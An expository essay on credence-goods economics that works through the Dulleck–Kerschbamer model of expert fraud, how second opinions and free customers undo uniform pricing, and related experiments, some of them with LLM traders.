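# Commitment and customer homogeneity assumptions in credence-goods theory

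## The standard model of expert fraud and its four assumptions

A credence good is a good or service whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, often even after the purchase. Common examples are car repairs, dental work, legal advice and taxi rides in a strange city. The seller, whom economists call an expert, both diagnoses the problem and sells the remedy, so she may profit from a false diagnosis. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) presents the standard model of such markets and gives conditions under which posted prices alone keep experts honest. Two of these conditions are commitment, which means that a customer must accept treatment from the expert who diagnosed him, and homogeneity, which means that all customers are alike. A good deal of credence-goods theory concerns what happens without them. Both also have counterparts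 in AI training, where raters often have to choose one of the outputs they are shown and developers pool the judgements of raters who differ.

### Where the category comes from

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when buyers learn their quality. Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothing, by looking it over before they pay. They learn the quality of an experience good, such as wine, by consuming it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers may not learn even after consuming them. For example, a driver whose car runs again after a garage has replaced the engine doesn't know whether an oil change would have fixed it.

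*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) contrasts car repairs with wine. Better wine is always worth more to the drinker, and once he knows the prices he can say which quality he wants. A more extensive repair than the car needs is worth no more to its owner than a sufficient one, and he can't say which repair he wants because he doesn't know what is wrong. The paper also distinguishes this meaning of "credence goods" from a second one, which covers goods whose buyers know what they want but can't check that they got it, such as organic food or tuna caught without harm to dolphins. The standard model deals with buyers who don't know what they need.

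Plenty of evidence shows that experts exploit this ignorance. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a field experiment in which one patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 recommended treatment. The review also describes an undercover study of American garages in which more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. The standard model is a puzzling benchmark because, under its conditions, none of this should happen.

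### The game, move by move

Each customer has a problem that is either minor or major. He knows he has a problem and knows the probability h that it is major, but he doesn't know which type it is. The minor treatment costs the expert c and cures only a minor problem. The major treatment costs her C, which is more than c, and cures both types. A cure is worth v to the customer whichever problem he had.

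1. Every expert posts two take-it-or-leave-it prices, p for the minor treatment and P for the major one.
2. The customer sees all the prices and decides whether to visit an expert, and which one. If he stays at home he gets zero.
3. The expert diagnoses him and learns for certain which problem he has. The diagnosis costs him d.
4. She recommends the minor or the major treatment.
5. He accepts or refuses. If he refuses, she earns nothing from him and he has lost d, though he may go and see someone else.
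6. If he accepts, she treats him, and the treatment she gives need not be the one she recommended.
7. She bills him for the treatment she recommended.

The expert ends up with the price on the bill minus the cost of the treatment she gave. The customer ends up with v if he is cured and zero if he isn't, minus the bill and minus d. Leaving the bill and the diagnosis aside, this is what he gets:

| | Customer needs the minor treatment | Customer needs the major treatment |
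|---|---|---|
| **Customer gets the minor treatment** | v | 0 |
| **Customer gets the major treatment** | v | v |

The customer is satisfied in three of the four cells. The top right cell is the only one in which he finds out afterwards both what he needed and what he got. In the bottom row, he is cured in both cells and can't tell which one he is in.

As a running example, suppose the minor treatment costs c = 20, the major treatment costs C = 100, a diagnosis costs d = 10, and a cure is worth v = 150. One customer in four has a major problem, so h = 1/4. The average cost of correct treatment is then c + h(C − c) = 40 per customer. Together, the expert and customer can gain at most 150 − 10 − 40 = 100 from an average visit. Even the major treatment is worth having because v exceeds C + d. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume this throughout, so leaving a customer untreated is always wasteful.

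Everyone in the game is assumed to know v, h, c and C. Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit that this is a strong assumption about customers. A car owner who can't tell a worn gasket from a dead engine is assumed to know what both repairs cost the garage. The argument for verifiable treatments depends on customers knowing these costs.

### Three kinds of fraud

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer illustrate the possible frauds with a mechanic repairing a leaking cooler in a car. Undertreatment is replacing the gasket when the whole cooler needs replacing, so the leak comes back. Overtreatment is replacing the cooler when a new gasket would have been enough. Overcharging is replacing the gasket but billing for a cooler.

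Undertreatment and overtreatment waste resources. Overcharging at first only moves money from the customer to the expert, but it becomes wasteful once people put off repairs or shop around for fear of it. In the numerical example, suppose an expert posts prices of 20 and 100 and meets a customer with a minor problem. If she overtreats him, she collects 100, spends 100 and earns nothing. If she overcharges him, she collects 100, spends 20 and earns 80. Either way, the customer pays 110 in all for a cure worth 150 and is left with 40, instead of the 120 he would have kept with honest service. An expert who can get away with a false bill therefore never overtreats, and overtreatment becomes a concern only when customers can check the bill.

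### The four assumptions

Each of three assumptions takes a choice out of the game, and the fourth makes all customers' games identical.

- **Commitment** deletes move 5. Once the expert has made a recommendation, the customer has to go through with a treatment from her.
- **Liability** restricts move 6. An expert can't give the minor treatment when the customer needs the major one, which rules out undertreatment.
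- **Verifiability** also works on move 6. An expert can't charge for the major treatment after giving the minor one, so she simply carries out what she recommended, and overcharging drops out.
- **Homogeneity** deletes nothing. With many customers the model is just many copies of the same small game running side by side, and homogeneity puts the same h and the same v into every copy. An expert then has no reason to design different offers for different people.

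Dulleck and Kerschbamer use commitment as shorthand for a fact about costs, not as a literal ban on leaving after a diagnosis. One expert can often diagnose and treat far more cheaply than two experts can do the two jobs separately, a saving known as economies of scope. Darby and Karni had already noted that it is easier to repair a transmission, or treat a patient's abdomen, while it is open than to close it and start again elsewhere. If the saving is large enough, the customer is in effect tied to the expert who made the diagnosis. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, also interpret the condition in terms of costs that keep customers from seeking a second opinion, and mention medical problems that a doctor can diagnose only by an invasive procedure.

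In the model, d is the size of this saving. Every expert insists on diagnosing a customer herself before treating him, so consulting r experts costs him rd. Each d includes his time and trouble in getting to the expert and a fair fee for the diagnosis. If d is very large, a customer who is free to leave behaves much like one who isn't. In the numerical example, d is only 10, while the costs of the two treatments differ by 80, so the assumption that customers can't leave does restrict what they can do.

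An expert who agrees to diagnose a customer is also obliged to treat him at her posted price, even at a loss. This second half of the assumption is easy to overlook, but it affects the price under liability.

### Why prices keep experts honest

According to Proposition 1 of the 2006 paper, "market institutions solve the fraudulent expert problem at no cost" if homogeneity and commitment hold, along with liability, verifiability, or both. Every customer visits an expert and gets the treatment he needs, and nobody pays for a second diagnosis. The proof uses three lemmas, one for each combination of liability and verifiability, and relies on two different mechanisms.

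Suppose first that treatments are verifiable and experts aren't liable (Lemma 1). An expert can't pad the bill, but she can still choose the wrong treatment, and she will choose whichever one carries the higher markup, meaning price minus cost. Customers can work this out from the posted prices before they set foot in the shop. Take an expert who charges 20 for the minor treatment, exactly its cost, and consider three possible prices for the major one:

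- At P = 99 she would lose 1 on every major treatment, so she gives everyone the minor one. A customer expects to be cured three times in four and to come out 3/4 × 150 − 20 − 10 = 82.5 ahead.
- At P = 101 she earns 1 on every major treatment and gives everyone that. The customer is sure of a cure and keeps 150 − 101 − 10 = 39.
- At P = 100 she earns the same on both and has no reason to give the wrong one. The customer gets the right treatment at an average price of 40 and keeps 100.

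Customers gain a great deal when the markups are equal, and an expert who posts equal markups can charge for that gain. Suppose a single expert has no rivals. If her prices tempt her to give everyone the major treatment, customers will pay at most v − d = 140, and she earns 40 on each. If they tempt her to give everyone the minor treatment, customers will pay at most (1 − h)v − d = 102.5, and she earns 82.5. With equal markups, she can set each markup at v − d − c − h(C − c) = 100, so she charges 120 for the minor treatment and 200 for the major one, and treats everyone correctly. She has no scruples about cheating, but she collects the whole gain from trade, so any waste would reduce her own profit.

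The same reasoning applies when two or more experts compete. Suppose one of them attracts customers with prices that lead her to give everyone the major treatment at 105, earning 5 on each. She could switch to equal markups of 65, charging 85 and 165. Her customers would be as well off as before, because they would still be cured and the average bill would still be 105. Her profit per customer would rise from 5 to 65, because she would save the 60 that overtreatment had cost her on average. Unequal markups therefore can't last. Equal markups above zero can't last either, because a rival can always undercut them. No expert in the model runs out of capacity, so two are enough to push prices down to cost. They charge 20 for the minor treatment and 100 for the major one, and customers keep the surplus of 100 that a single expert would have taken.

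Under liability without verifiability (Lemma 2), the expert must cure the customer, so she cannot undertreat. Overtreating would only raise her costs, because the customer can't see which treatment he gets. She can still overcharge, and if her two prices differ, she will always bill the higher one. Customers expect this and compare experts by the higher price alone, so each expert in effect has a uniform price. Competition brings that price down to the average cost of correct treatment, c + h(C − c) = 40, while a single expert sets it at v − d = 140.

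| | Verifiability only | Liability only | Who gets the gain of 100 per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two or more experts** | 20 and 100 | 40 for either treatment | customers |
| **One expert** | 120 and 200 | 140 for either treatment | the expert |

Each uniform price is the average of the corresponding equal-markup prices, weighted three to one toward the price for a minor problem (20 and 100 give 40, and 120 and 200 give 140). The single expert therefore earns an average of 100 per customer under either rule. Unlike equal markups, uniform prices make customers with minor problems subsidize those with major ones. At a uniform price of 40, the expert makes 20 on each minor problem and loses 60 on each major one. Commitment keeps the customers with minor problems from switching to an expert who would charge them less.

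Commitment also obliges the expert to treat every customer she diagnoses. If she could send customers away after the diagnosis, she would refuse every major case at a price of 40. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that without this obligation, she would still serve everyone honestly, but the uniform price would change. It would have to be at least 100 for her to be willing to treat major cases.

The commitment assumption also matters for the single expert's pricing. She charges 200 for a major treatment, though a cure is worth only 150 to the customer. Her customers pay 140 on average and break even, but one in four learns after the diagnosis that he will be charged 200. He would like to leave at that point but can't under commitment.

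When liability and verifiability both hold (Lemma 3), overtreatment is the only possible fraud, and it is prevented if the markup on the major treatment is no larger than the markup on the minor one. Many price pairs meet this condition, so competing experts could charge 20 and 100, 30 and 70, or 40 for both, as long as the average is 40. When neither assumption holds, prices cannot prevent fraud, and the expert gives everyone the minor treatment but bills for the major one. In the example, competition would lower that bill to 20. Customers would still come, because a three-in-four chance of a cure is worth that price, but each would keep 82.5 instead of 100. If more than four in five customers had major problems, no customers would come and the market would vanish.

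The proof also relies on an assumption that isn't among the four. At equal markups, an expert earns the same whether she cheats or not. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that she then gives the right treatment, and that everyone knows she will. They defend this by saying that a slight feeling of guilt would have the same effect. Without the assumption, the game has other equilibria, in which customers distrust an expert because she posts equal markups, and the prices give them no reason to think otherwise. They find these equilibria implausible. Honesty therefore depends on a tie-break under verifiability but not under liability, where the law rules out undertreatment and a uniform price removes any gain from false billing.

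### What happens when people play the game

In a laboratory experiment, Dulleck and colleagues had 936 participants trade in sixteen versions of the market, varying whether liability, verifiability, reputation and competition were present. In theory, either liability or verifiability should be enough for efficiency, but liability made a crucial difference and verifiability at best a minor one. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers still provided insufficient treatment.

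Recent experiments with AI traders use the same game and suggest where the reasoning breaks down. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 language model play four experts and four customers. Half of all problems are major, the treatments cost 2 and 6, and a cure is worth 10. Theory predicts prices of 3 and 7 under verifiability and a uniform price of 5 under liability. (Experts earn 1 per customer here instead of zero because they require a positive profit and prices must be whole numbers.) In single-round play, markets largely broke down unless experts were liable or were instructed to care about total welfare. The AI customers looked at how high prices were and paid little attention to markups, whereas Lemma 1 relies on customers drawing inferences from markups. Similarly, in the earlier experiments of *From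 Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) found that verifiability did not improve efficiency in markets of human buyers and sellers, while liability did.

These experiments test only the liability and verifiability assumptions of Proposition 1, though. All of them impose homogeneity and commitment, because the customers are identical and a customer who approaches an expert has to accept what she provides at her price.

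### How realistic the conditions are

Some real prices resemble those in the lemmas. Many garages set a standard time for each job and charge a uniform hourly rate, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer read as possible evidence of equal margins. Insurance brokers and travel agents earn similar margins on whatever they sell. Other sellers charge uniform prices. American health maintenance organizations charge members a constant fee for their care, and in many cities taxis charge a fixed fare to the airport.

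Dulleck and Kerschbamer also acknowledge a case that their result doesn't fit. A car needs either a new fuse or a new engine. The owner can see whether the engine is new, and he won't pay unless the car runs, so verifiability and liability both hold. Most people would still worry about being sold an engine they didn't need. For the proposition to apply, a garage with idle time would have to earn as much profit on the fuse as on the engine, but customers wouldn't accept such a markup on a fuse, and the garage's reputation would soon suffer. The monopolist in the numerical example has the same difficulty, since she charges 120 for a job that costs her 20. Half in jest, Dulleck and Kerschbamer advise readers to choose an expert with a long queue. A busy mechanic gives up other work to fit an engine, so the engine may carry a larger markup without giving him a reason to recommend it unnecessarily.

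Liability and verifiability are hard to achieve in practice. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that liability requires someone to verify the outcome, and a court can hardly establish that a patient's headache has gone. A repaired car may break down weeks later for unrelated reasons, or because its owner neglected it. Verifiability requires someone to check the input, and the worn part a mechanic hands over may have come from another car.

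In their discussion of real markets, Dulleck and Kerschbamer examine the other three assumptions case by case but set homogeneity aside, noting in a parenthesis that, strictly speaking, it "is never satisfied in practice". In car repair, for example, some customers have older cars than others, some need the car more, and some know enough about engines to make a mechanic careful. Whether these differences matter depends on what the expert can do with them, and the basic model assumes they don't exist.

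In their view, the commitment assumption holds in some trades and fails in others. It fits the repair of a broken part inside a gearbox, where the mechanic has done most of the work by the time he finds the fault, and a second diagnosis would reveal nothing that the repair won't reveal anyway. Taxi passengers commit themselves by not asking which route the driver means to take. In medicine, the assumption fits surgery, where the surgeon may see what is wrong only after opening the patient up. It fits drug prescriptions much less well, because a patient who doubts a prescription can leave it unfilled and pay for another consultation with a different doctor.

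## Free customers and hidden treatments: how second opinions undo the uniform price

The commitment assumption rules out a patient leaving a prescription unfilled and seeing another doctor. In the market of Lemma 2, experts are liable for a cure, but nobody can check which treatment they gave. Under commitment, competing experts in this market charge everyone 40 and gain nothing from a false diagnosis. If customers can leave after a diagnosis, the price of 40 doesn't last, and customers pay for second diagnoses that add nothing to their treatment.

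### The subsidy inside the uniform price

At a price of 40, the three customers in four with minor problems each overpay by 20, which covers the loss on the fourth. This transfer averages h(1 − h)(C − c) per customer, or 15 in the example.

Before the diagnosis, nobody minds the uniform price, because every customer has the same one-in-four chance of having a major problem and being subsidized by the others. The price works like insurance, with the premium included in the bill. Customers with minor problems would rather buy elsewhere at a lower price, but they don't know that their problems are minor. A rival who wants their business therefore has to identify them, which she can do by setting prices that make customers with major problems leave after the diagnosis.

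Suppose she posts 35 for the minor treatment and 200 for the major one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this cream skimming. Nobody will ever pay her the 200, since the expert down the road charges 40 and a second diagnosis costs only 10. The absurd price nevertheless has a use, because it makes her diagnosis believable:

- If the customer has a major problem, liability forbids her to give him the minor treatment. If she told him that his problem was minor, she would have to spend 100 on curing him and could bill only 35. She tells him the truth, and he leaves.
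- If he has a minor problem and she calls it major, he leaves too and she earns nothing. If she tells him the truth, she earns 15.

The expert is honest with everyone, although her two prices differ and nobody can check her work. Under commitment, she would have billed every customer 200 at the same prices.

### How cheap a second diagnosis has to be

The rival's offer attracts customers only if it saves them money on average. A customer who goes to a uniform-price expert pays 10 for the diagnosis and 40 for the treatment, 50 in all. If he tries the rival first, he pays 10 for her diagnosis. Three times in four he then pays her minor price p, and one time in four he moves on and pays 40 plus another 10. He prefers the rival if

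10 + ¾p + ¼(40 + 10) ≤ 50,

so she can charge up to 36.67 for a treatment that costs her 20. In general, her highest price is

c + h(C − c) − hd/(1 − h).

This is the uniform price minus a discount that compensates customers for the risk of a wasted visit. The deviation pays if this price exceeds c, which simplifies to

d < (1 − h)(C − c).

In the example, the threshold is 60 and d is only 10. Multiplying both sides of the condition by h shows where it comes from. The right-hand side becomes h(1 − h)(C − c), the subsidy of 15 per customer that the rival can stop paying. The left-hand side becomes hd, the 2.5 per customer that the rival's method of sorting wastes on second diagnoses. If she charges the full 36.67, she earns the difference, 12.5, on the average customer who walks in.

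The inequality defines when a customer is "in effect" tied to his expert. Suppose a diagnosis cost 70 instead of 10, and a cure were worth 200, so that treatment still made sense. The rival could then charge at most 16.67 for the minor treatment, which is less than it costs her. Customers would be free to leave, but no rival would offer them a reason to, so the uniform price of 40 would survive.

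The threshold also depends on how common major problems are. If nine customers in ten had one, the threshold would fall to 8, and the original diagnosis cost of 10 would be enough to protect the uniform price. A specialist in minor treatments would have to send nearly everyone away, and the few she treated couldn't make up for the wasted visits.

The threshold would be higher if experts could turn customers away after the diagnosis. The uniform price would then be 100 instead of 40, experts would earn 80 on each minor case, and a rival would have much more room to undercut them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the threshold for this case as (1 − h)(C − c)/h, which is 240 in the example.

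### Specialists

The experts who still charge 40 no longer see customers with minor problems. They lose 60 on each of the others, so they have to raise their price to 100. Other experts copy the rival and compete her price down from 36.67 to 20. The market settles into this pattern, which Wolinsky (1993) first derived in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* and Dulleck and Kerschbamer reproduce as their Lemma 7.

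In this specialization equilibrium, some experts charge 20 for the minor treatment and more than 110 for the major one. Others charge 100 for the major treatment and at most 100 for the minor one. Every customer first visits an expert of the first kind. If she finds a minor problem, she treats him for 20. If she finds a major one, he refuses her price and pays an expert of the second kind 100 to treat it. The lemma requires at least four experts, two of each kind, so that competition keeps the prices of 20 and 100 at cost.

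Everyone gets the right treatment and nobody receives a false bill. The expected cost to a customer is

d + (1 − h)c + h(C + d) = 10 + 15 + 27.5 = 52.5.

Under commitment it was 50. The difference is hd, because one customer in four pays for a second diagnosis that only confirms the first. This loss grows with d and approaches 15 per customer as d nears the threshold of 60. Beyond that threshold, the uniform price returns and the loss disappears.

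A customer with a minor problem now spends 30 in total instead of 50, and one with a major problem spends 120 instead of 50. The customers in the model care only about average spending, so they lose only 2.5 on average. Real customers who dislike risk would lose more, because the uniform price had protected them against the large bill. Before diagnosis, every customer would be better off in a market where nobody could leave. But no single customer can restore the uniform price by promising to stay, because it depends on the other customers staying too.

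An expert might try to restore the uniform price by offering to treat any problem at one price. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's proof shows why this fails. When cheap experts are available, customers will visit them first and come to her only with major problems, unless her price is low enough to make the first visit not worthwhile. In the example, her price would have to be below 23.33, but treating a representative mix of cases costs her an average of 40 per customer. At any price that covers this average, she attracts only customers with major problems, who cost her 100 each.

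Customers have no reason to skip the cheap expert. Going straight to an expensive one costs 110 for certain. Trying the cheap one first is better as long as d is below 240, a weaker condition than the one that breaks the uniform price. Sülzle and Wambach (2002), in *Insurance in a Market for Credence Goods*, show how health insurance changes this choice. A patient who pays only a share of each bill but bears all the trouble of a visit gains less from trying the cheap doctor first, and the limit on d shrinks in proportion to his share. With the numbers used here, a patient who pays less than about 4 percent of his bills would go directly to the expensive doctor, and specialization would collapse.

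In Wolinsky's model, unlike in Lemma 7, experts may refuse to treat a customer after the diagnosis, and they choose a policy for recommending treatments, which customers can't observe, when they post prices. He also places specialization within a wider account of how such markets are organized. Customers discipline experts by shopping around when search and diagnosis are cheap, but when they are expensive, experts are disciplined by concern for their reputations. Wolinsky's 1991 working paper of the same title adds that cheap and accurate diagnosis favors binding advance estimates, which customers can compare. Otherwise experts are more likely to bill after the job is done. Lemma 7 describes a market with advance estimates, since the cheap expert's customer can refuse only because he hears the price before she starts work.

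### Overcharging when customers sometimes leave

Specialization keeps experts honest, but earlier work had found frequent lies in the same kind of market. Dulleck and Kerschbamer trace that result to a 1987 article by the economists Carolyn Pitchik and Andrew Schotter, and reconstruct it in Lemma 6. Pitchik and Schotter (1988) added a one-page correction to the article in *Honesty in a Model of Strategic Information Transmission*. In the lemma, all experts post the same two prices, P = C for the major treatment and p = c + Δ for the minor one, where the markup Δ is positive and p stays below P. An expert earns nothing from treating a major problem. If the problem is minor, she earns Δ by billing honestly or the larger amount C − c by overcharging.

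At such prices, experts and customers both randomize in equilibrium. If experts never lied, customers would have no reason to seek a second opinion, but if customers never sought one, experts would always lie. An expert recommends the major treatment to a customer with a minor problem with probability ω. A customer whose first expert recommends the major treatment accepts it with probability α and otherwise goes to a second expert, whose recommendation he always accepts. Each side randomizes only if its two options are equally good, which gives two equations for ω and α.

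For the customer, the cost of another diagnosis has to equal what he can expect to save by it:

d = (C − c − Δ) × (1 − h)ω(1 − ω) / [h + (1 − h)ω].

For the expert, the sure markup on an honest bill has to equal the average return on a false one:

Δ = (C − c) × [α + ω(1 − α)] / [1 + ω(1 − α)].

If Δ = 50, then p = 70 and P = 100, and the solution is ω = 1/3 and α = 4/7.

A quarter of customers have a major problem, and experts tell them so. The other three quarters have a minor problem, but experts lie to a third of them, which is another quarter of all customers. A customer who hears "major" therefore has an even chance of having only a minor problem. If he does, a second expert tells him the truth with probability ⅔, which saves him 30. His expected saving from a second opinion is ½ × ⅔ × 30 = 10, which equals the cost of the visit.

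If the second expert also says "major", the chance that the customer's problem is minor drops to one in four. A third opinion would save him only 5 on average but cost 10, so he stops searching and pays.

Suppose a customer with a minor problem visits the expert, who can't tell whether he has already seen someone else. Of every eight such visitors, seven are on their first visit and one is on his second. If she tells all eight that they need the major treatment, four of the seven newcomers accept, and so does the returning customer. She collects 80 from each of these five, an average of 50 per visitor, which is what she would have earned by being honest. A customer seeking a second opinion is the easiest to cheat, because he will take a second major recommendation as confirmation of the first.

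Half of all customers are first told that their problem is major, and three in seven of those refuse treatment, so about 21 percent of customers make a second visit. Roughly 24 percent of customers with minor problems pay 100 for a treatment that costs 20, some of them after two false diagnoses. The total costs per customer, including diagnoses, compare as follows.

| | Cost with a minor problem | Cost with a major problem | Average cost | Spent on second diagnoses | Experts' profit |
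|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commitment, uniform price of 40** | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| **Specialization, prices of 20 and 100** | 30 | 120 | 52.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| **Overcharging, prices of 70 and 100** | 88.6 | 114.3 | 95 | 2.1 | 42.9 |

Overcharging wastes slightly less than specialization does, because fewer customers make a second visit. But it is far worse for customers, who pay 95 instead of 52.5. The experts receive the whole difference as profit, along with the small saving on second diagnoses.

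Sülzle and Wambach solve the equations for doctors who charge fixed fees and usually find two solutions, one with little fraud and one with a lot. In the example, the two coincide at a minor price of 70, which is also the highest minor price at which customers would search at all. If the price were 60, experts might overcharge 14 percent of minor cases, with 19 percent of customers making a second visit, or they might overcharge 61 percent, with 51 percent making one. The model doesn't determine which of these occurs. More fraud gives customers more reason to look elsewhere, so more of the patients a doctor sees are on their second visit. Those patients accept any recommendation, which makes fraud more profitable.

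A third equilibrium always exists, in which every expert lies about every minor problem and every customer accepts. A second opinion is useless there because the second expert lies too. Sülzle and Wambach point out that total welfare is highest in this equilibrium of the three, because every customer is cured, the false bills only transfer money from customers to experts, and nobody spends anything on a second diagnosis. This ranking assumes that all customers want treatment whatever it costs them. If high bills drove some of them away, universal fraud would also be wasteful.

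### Why this outcome needs restricted prices

The overcharging equilibrium depends on a rule that keeps the price of the major treatment between C and C + d, here between 100 and 110. The lower limit stops experts from offering a uniform price below 100, and the upper limit stops them from specializing in minor problems. To prove that she is honest about minor problems, an expert has to charge so much for the major treatment that nobody would accept it from her. Even at 110, a customer would lose nothing by accepting, because he would pay 100 elsewhere plus 10 for another diagnosis.

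Without the rule, one expert can take the whole market. She posts a major price above 110, which makes her diagnosis trustworthy in the way described earlier, and a minor price of her choice. A customer who tries her first expects to pay

10 + ¾p + ¼(100 + 10),

and this is less than the 95 he pays now as long as p is below 76.67. She can therefore charge *more* than the going rate of 70 for the minor treatment and still attract every new customer, because they value a diagnosis they can believe. At just under 76.67 she earns about 42.5 on each of them. Even with only one competitor, her share of the old profits would have been 21.4 per customer. Wolinsky had suggested that overcharging might survive free pricing if few enough experts compete. Dulleck and Kerschbamer use this deviation to show that it can't, even when there are only two.

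Within the permitted range, the equilibrium also depends on what customers believe about an expert who posts unfamiliar prices. An expert might cut the minor price from 70 to 65 to win business, but in the proof, customers assume that anyone who departs from the usual prices will recommend the major treatment to everyone, so they avoid her. Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that some of these beliefs don't fit a stricter definition of equilibrium, so they claim only a "weak" one.

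They also call the price rule unrealistic. That seems too harsh for medicine, where Sülzle and Wambach observe that lobbyists and governments in many countries bargain centrally over doctors' fees. But fixed fees may not be enough to sustain overcharging, because an expert can specialize without changing her prices, by not owning the equipment for the major treatment. Suppose such a doctor charges the regulated 70 for a minor treatment. She gains nothing by calling a minor problem major, unless a colleague pays her for referrals. Her patients expect to spend 90 instead of 95. The overcharging outcome thus requires that experts cannot visibly give up major treatments, either through their prices or in some other way.

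Similar limits apply to the "optimal amount of fraud" that Darby and Karni described in 1973. Their firms increase unnecessary service until the risk of losing the customer cancels the gain from cheating him further. This resembles the trade-off in Lemma 6, except that the firms overtreat instead of overcharging. Overtreatment is profitable only where customers can check the bill, and in that case freely chosen prices remove the fraud, as explained below. Darby and Karni's equilibrium therefore also needs payoffs that the experts can't change.

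Recent work keeps the hidden treatments and the free customers but drops posted prices. In the model of Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel (2026), experts and customers bargain one to one, experts dislike lying, customers resent doing worse than the expert, and diagnoses can be wrong. Experts can then overprice by passing off a minor problem as a severe one, as in Lemma 6, and by inflating the price of the treatment they falsely recommend. The price rule in Lemma 6 nearly rules out such inflation, because P never exceeds the cost of a major treatment by more than the cost of one diagnosis.

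### Why visible treatments remove the problem

Lemma 8 states that when experts compete and customers can verify which treatment they received, the only equilibria are the honest ones of Lemmas 1 and 3, whether or not customers are committed.

Under verifiability without liability, experts charge what the treatments cost, 20 for the minor one and 100 for the major one, so no customer pays for anyone else. A rival who wants only the minor cases would have to charge less than 20 and would lose money. A customer who is told he needs the major treatment is free to get a second opinion but doesn't, because he would still pay 100 elsewhere, plus 10 for another diagnosis.

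Verifiability also breaks up existing specialization. Suppose all experts are specialists and customers spend 52.5 on average. A newcomer can offer both treatments at equal markups of 2, charging 22 and 102. Her customers never need a second diagnosis, so they spend 52 on average, and she makes a profit of 2 on each. Without verifiability, her offer would be worthless because customers would expect her to bill everyone 102.

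When treatments are hidden, an expert who wants to sell both honestly has to charge the same price for each. Some customers then subsidize others, so the uniform price holds only if the customers paying the subsidy can't leave. When treatments are visible, she can charge a different price for each. Customers still don't know which treatment they need, but they no longer have to subsidize each other to get an honest diagnosis.

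With both liability and verifiability, Lemma 3 allows many price pairs, including 40 for both treatments. That uniform price contains the same subsidy as before, and a rival can skim it in the same way. With a diagnosis cost of 10, the honest prices are safe from skimming only if the minor price is at most 23.33, which goes with a major price of at least 90. Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain more generally that verifiability allows experts to set prices close enough to cost to deter cream skimming. Competition pushes experts to prices at which the subsidy is too small to be worth skimming.

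### Backyard garages and dealers

The evidence for specialization is mainly Wolinsky's example of car repair, where backyard garages do only minor repairs and certified dealers offer the full range. Some drivers, presumably those whose time is worth less, try a backyard garage first and go to a dealer if the problem is serious. Dulleck and Kerschbamer repeat the example without adding data.

The pattern looks right, but it could have other causes. A small garage may avoid major repairs because it can't afford the tools, whatever its customers believe about its honesty. The drivers in the example also differ in how much they value their time, while customers in the model do not. Lemma 7 also applies only where customers can't verify the repair, yet Dulleck and Kerschbamer count car repair among the trades where verifiability probably holds, and they use its hourly rates as evidence for equal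 markups. If they are right, free customers shouldn't need specialists. Both descriptions may be true of different repairs, or of drivers who know more or less about engines, but car repair can hardly be clean evidence for two opposite cases.

A more direct test of the overcharging equilibrium also used garages. In *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, Rasch and Waibel (2015) start from Lemma 6 and defend its price rule by noting that most carmakers impose a price range for inspections on their garages. They used data from the German automobile club ADAC, whose experts planted the same five faults in members' cars, such as a dead license plate lamp and a low coolant level, and sent the cars in for inspection. A garage counted as overcharging if it billed for more repairs than it had carried out. Six of the 134 incorporated garages tested in 2006 and from 2008 to 2010 did so, or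 4.5 percent. An American field experiment by Henry Schneider had found a similar rate, with three cases in 51 visits.

Rasch and Waibel expected less overcharging where garages are close together, because getting a second opinion takes a driver less time there. As predicted, five of the six garages that overcharged had fewer competitors within ten kilometers than the median garage. But six cases are weak evidence, and the simple comparison between the two groups was only weakly significant (p = 0.096). Three of the six also had debts larger than their assets, compared with about 12 percent of the other garages, so financial trouble may matter at least as much as the threat of a second opinion.

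In the model, drivers limit overcharging by refusing recommendations. The test didn't observe this either, because the club accepted every recommendation, so it doesn't show how often ordinary drivers refuse one. The count is also a lower bound, since it misses garages that did a cheap repair and billed for a more expensive one, which is what overcharging means in Lemma 6.

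## Free customers and a single seller: when a high price is refused

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's Lemma 8 sets no condition on the number of experts, so it implies that a monopolist with verifiable treatments keeps her prices from Lemma 1 and treats everyone correctly even when customers may refuse. Fong, Liu and Wright (2014), in *On the role of verifiability and commitment in credence goods markets*, reach the opposite conclusion for an expert who isn't liable for the result and whose customers can verify treatments and turn down any recommendation. They find that, whatever the parameters, there are equilibria in which she makes fraudulent recommendations and some customers get the wrong treatment. The standard model's formulas show where the lemma goes wrong.

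### A price of 200 for a cure worth 150

Under commitment, the single expert charges 120 for the minor treatment and 200 for the major one, and customers with major problems have to pay. A free customer who learns that his problem is major has already spent 10 on the diagnosis, so he compares the price of 200 with the 150 that treatment is worth to him and refuses.

In general, the monopolist's price for the major treatment is v − d + (1 − h)(C − c). It exceeds the value of a cure by

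(1 − h)(C − c) − d,

which is 50 in the example. The excess is positive whenever d < (1 − h)(C − c), the same condition under which free customers break the uniform price in a competitive market with hidden treatments.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer omit the proof of Lemma 8, saying that it resembles the proof of Lemma 1. In a footnote on the monopoly case, they argue that customers won't quit because the expert's uniform price doesn't exceed v and their only alternative is to stay untreated. This is correct for the uniform price of 140 that she charges when she is liable and her treatments are hidden. But the footnote refers to Lemma 1, where treatments are visible and she charges two prices, one of them 200.

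In the proof of Lemma 1, the seller is honest because honesty earns her 100 per customer, compared with 82.5 for giving everyone the minor treatment and 40 for giving everyone the major one. A free customer would still accept the prices that yield 82.5 and 40. The right to refuse therefore lowers only the profit from honesty, by enough that honesty is no longer the most profitable option.

### What the seller does instead

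A free customer accepts the major treatment only if its price is at most 150, which leaves the expert a markup of at most 50. An honest expert has to earn the same markup on the minor treatment, so she charges 70 for it. She then makes 50 per customer, and customers keep the other 50.

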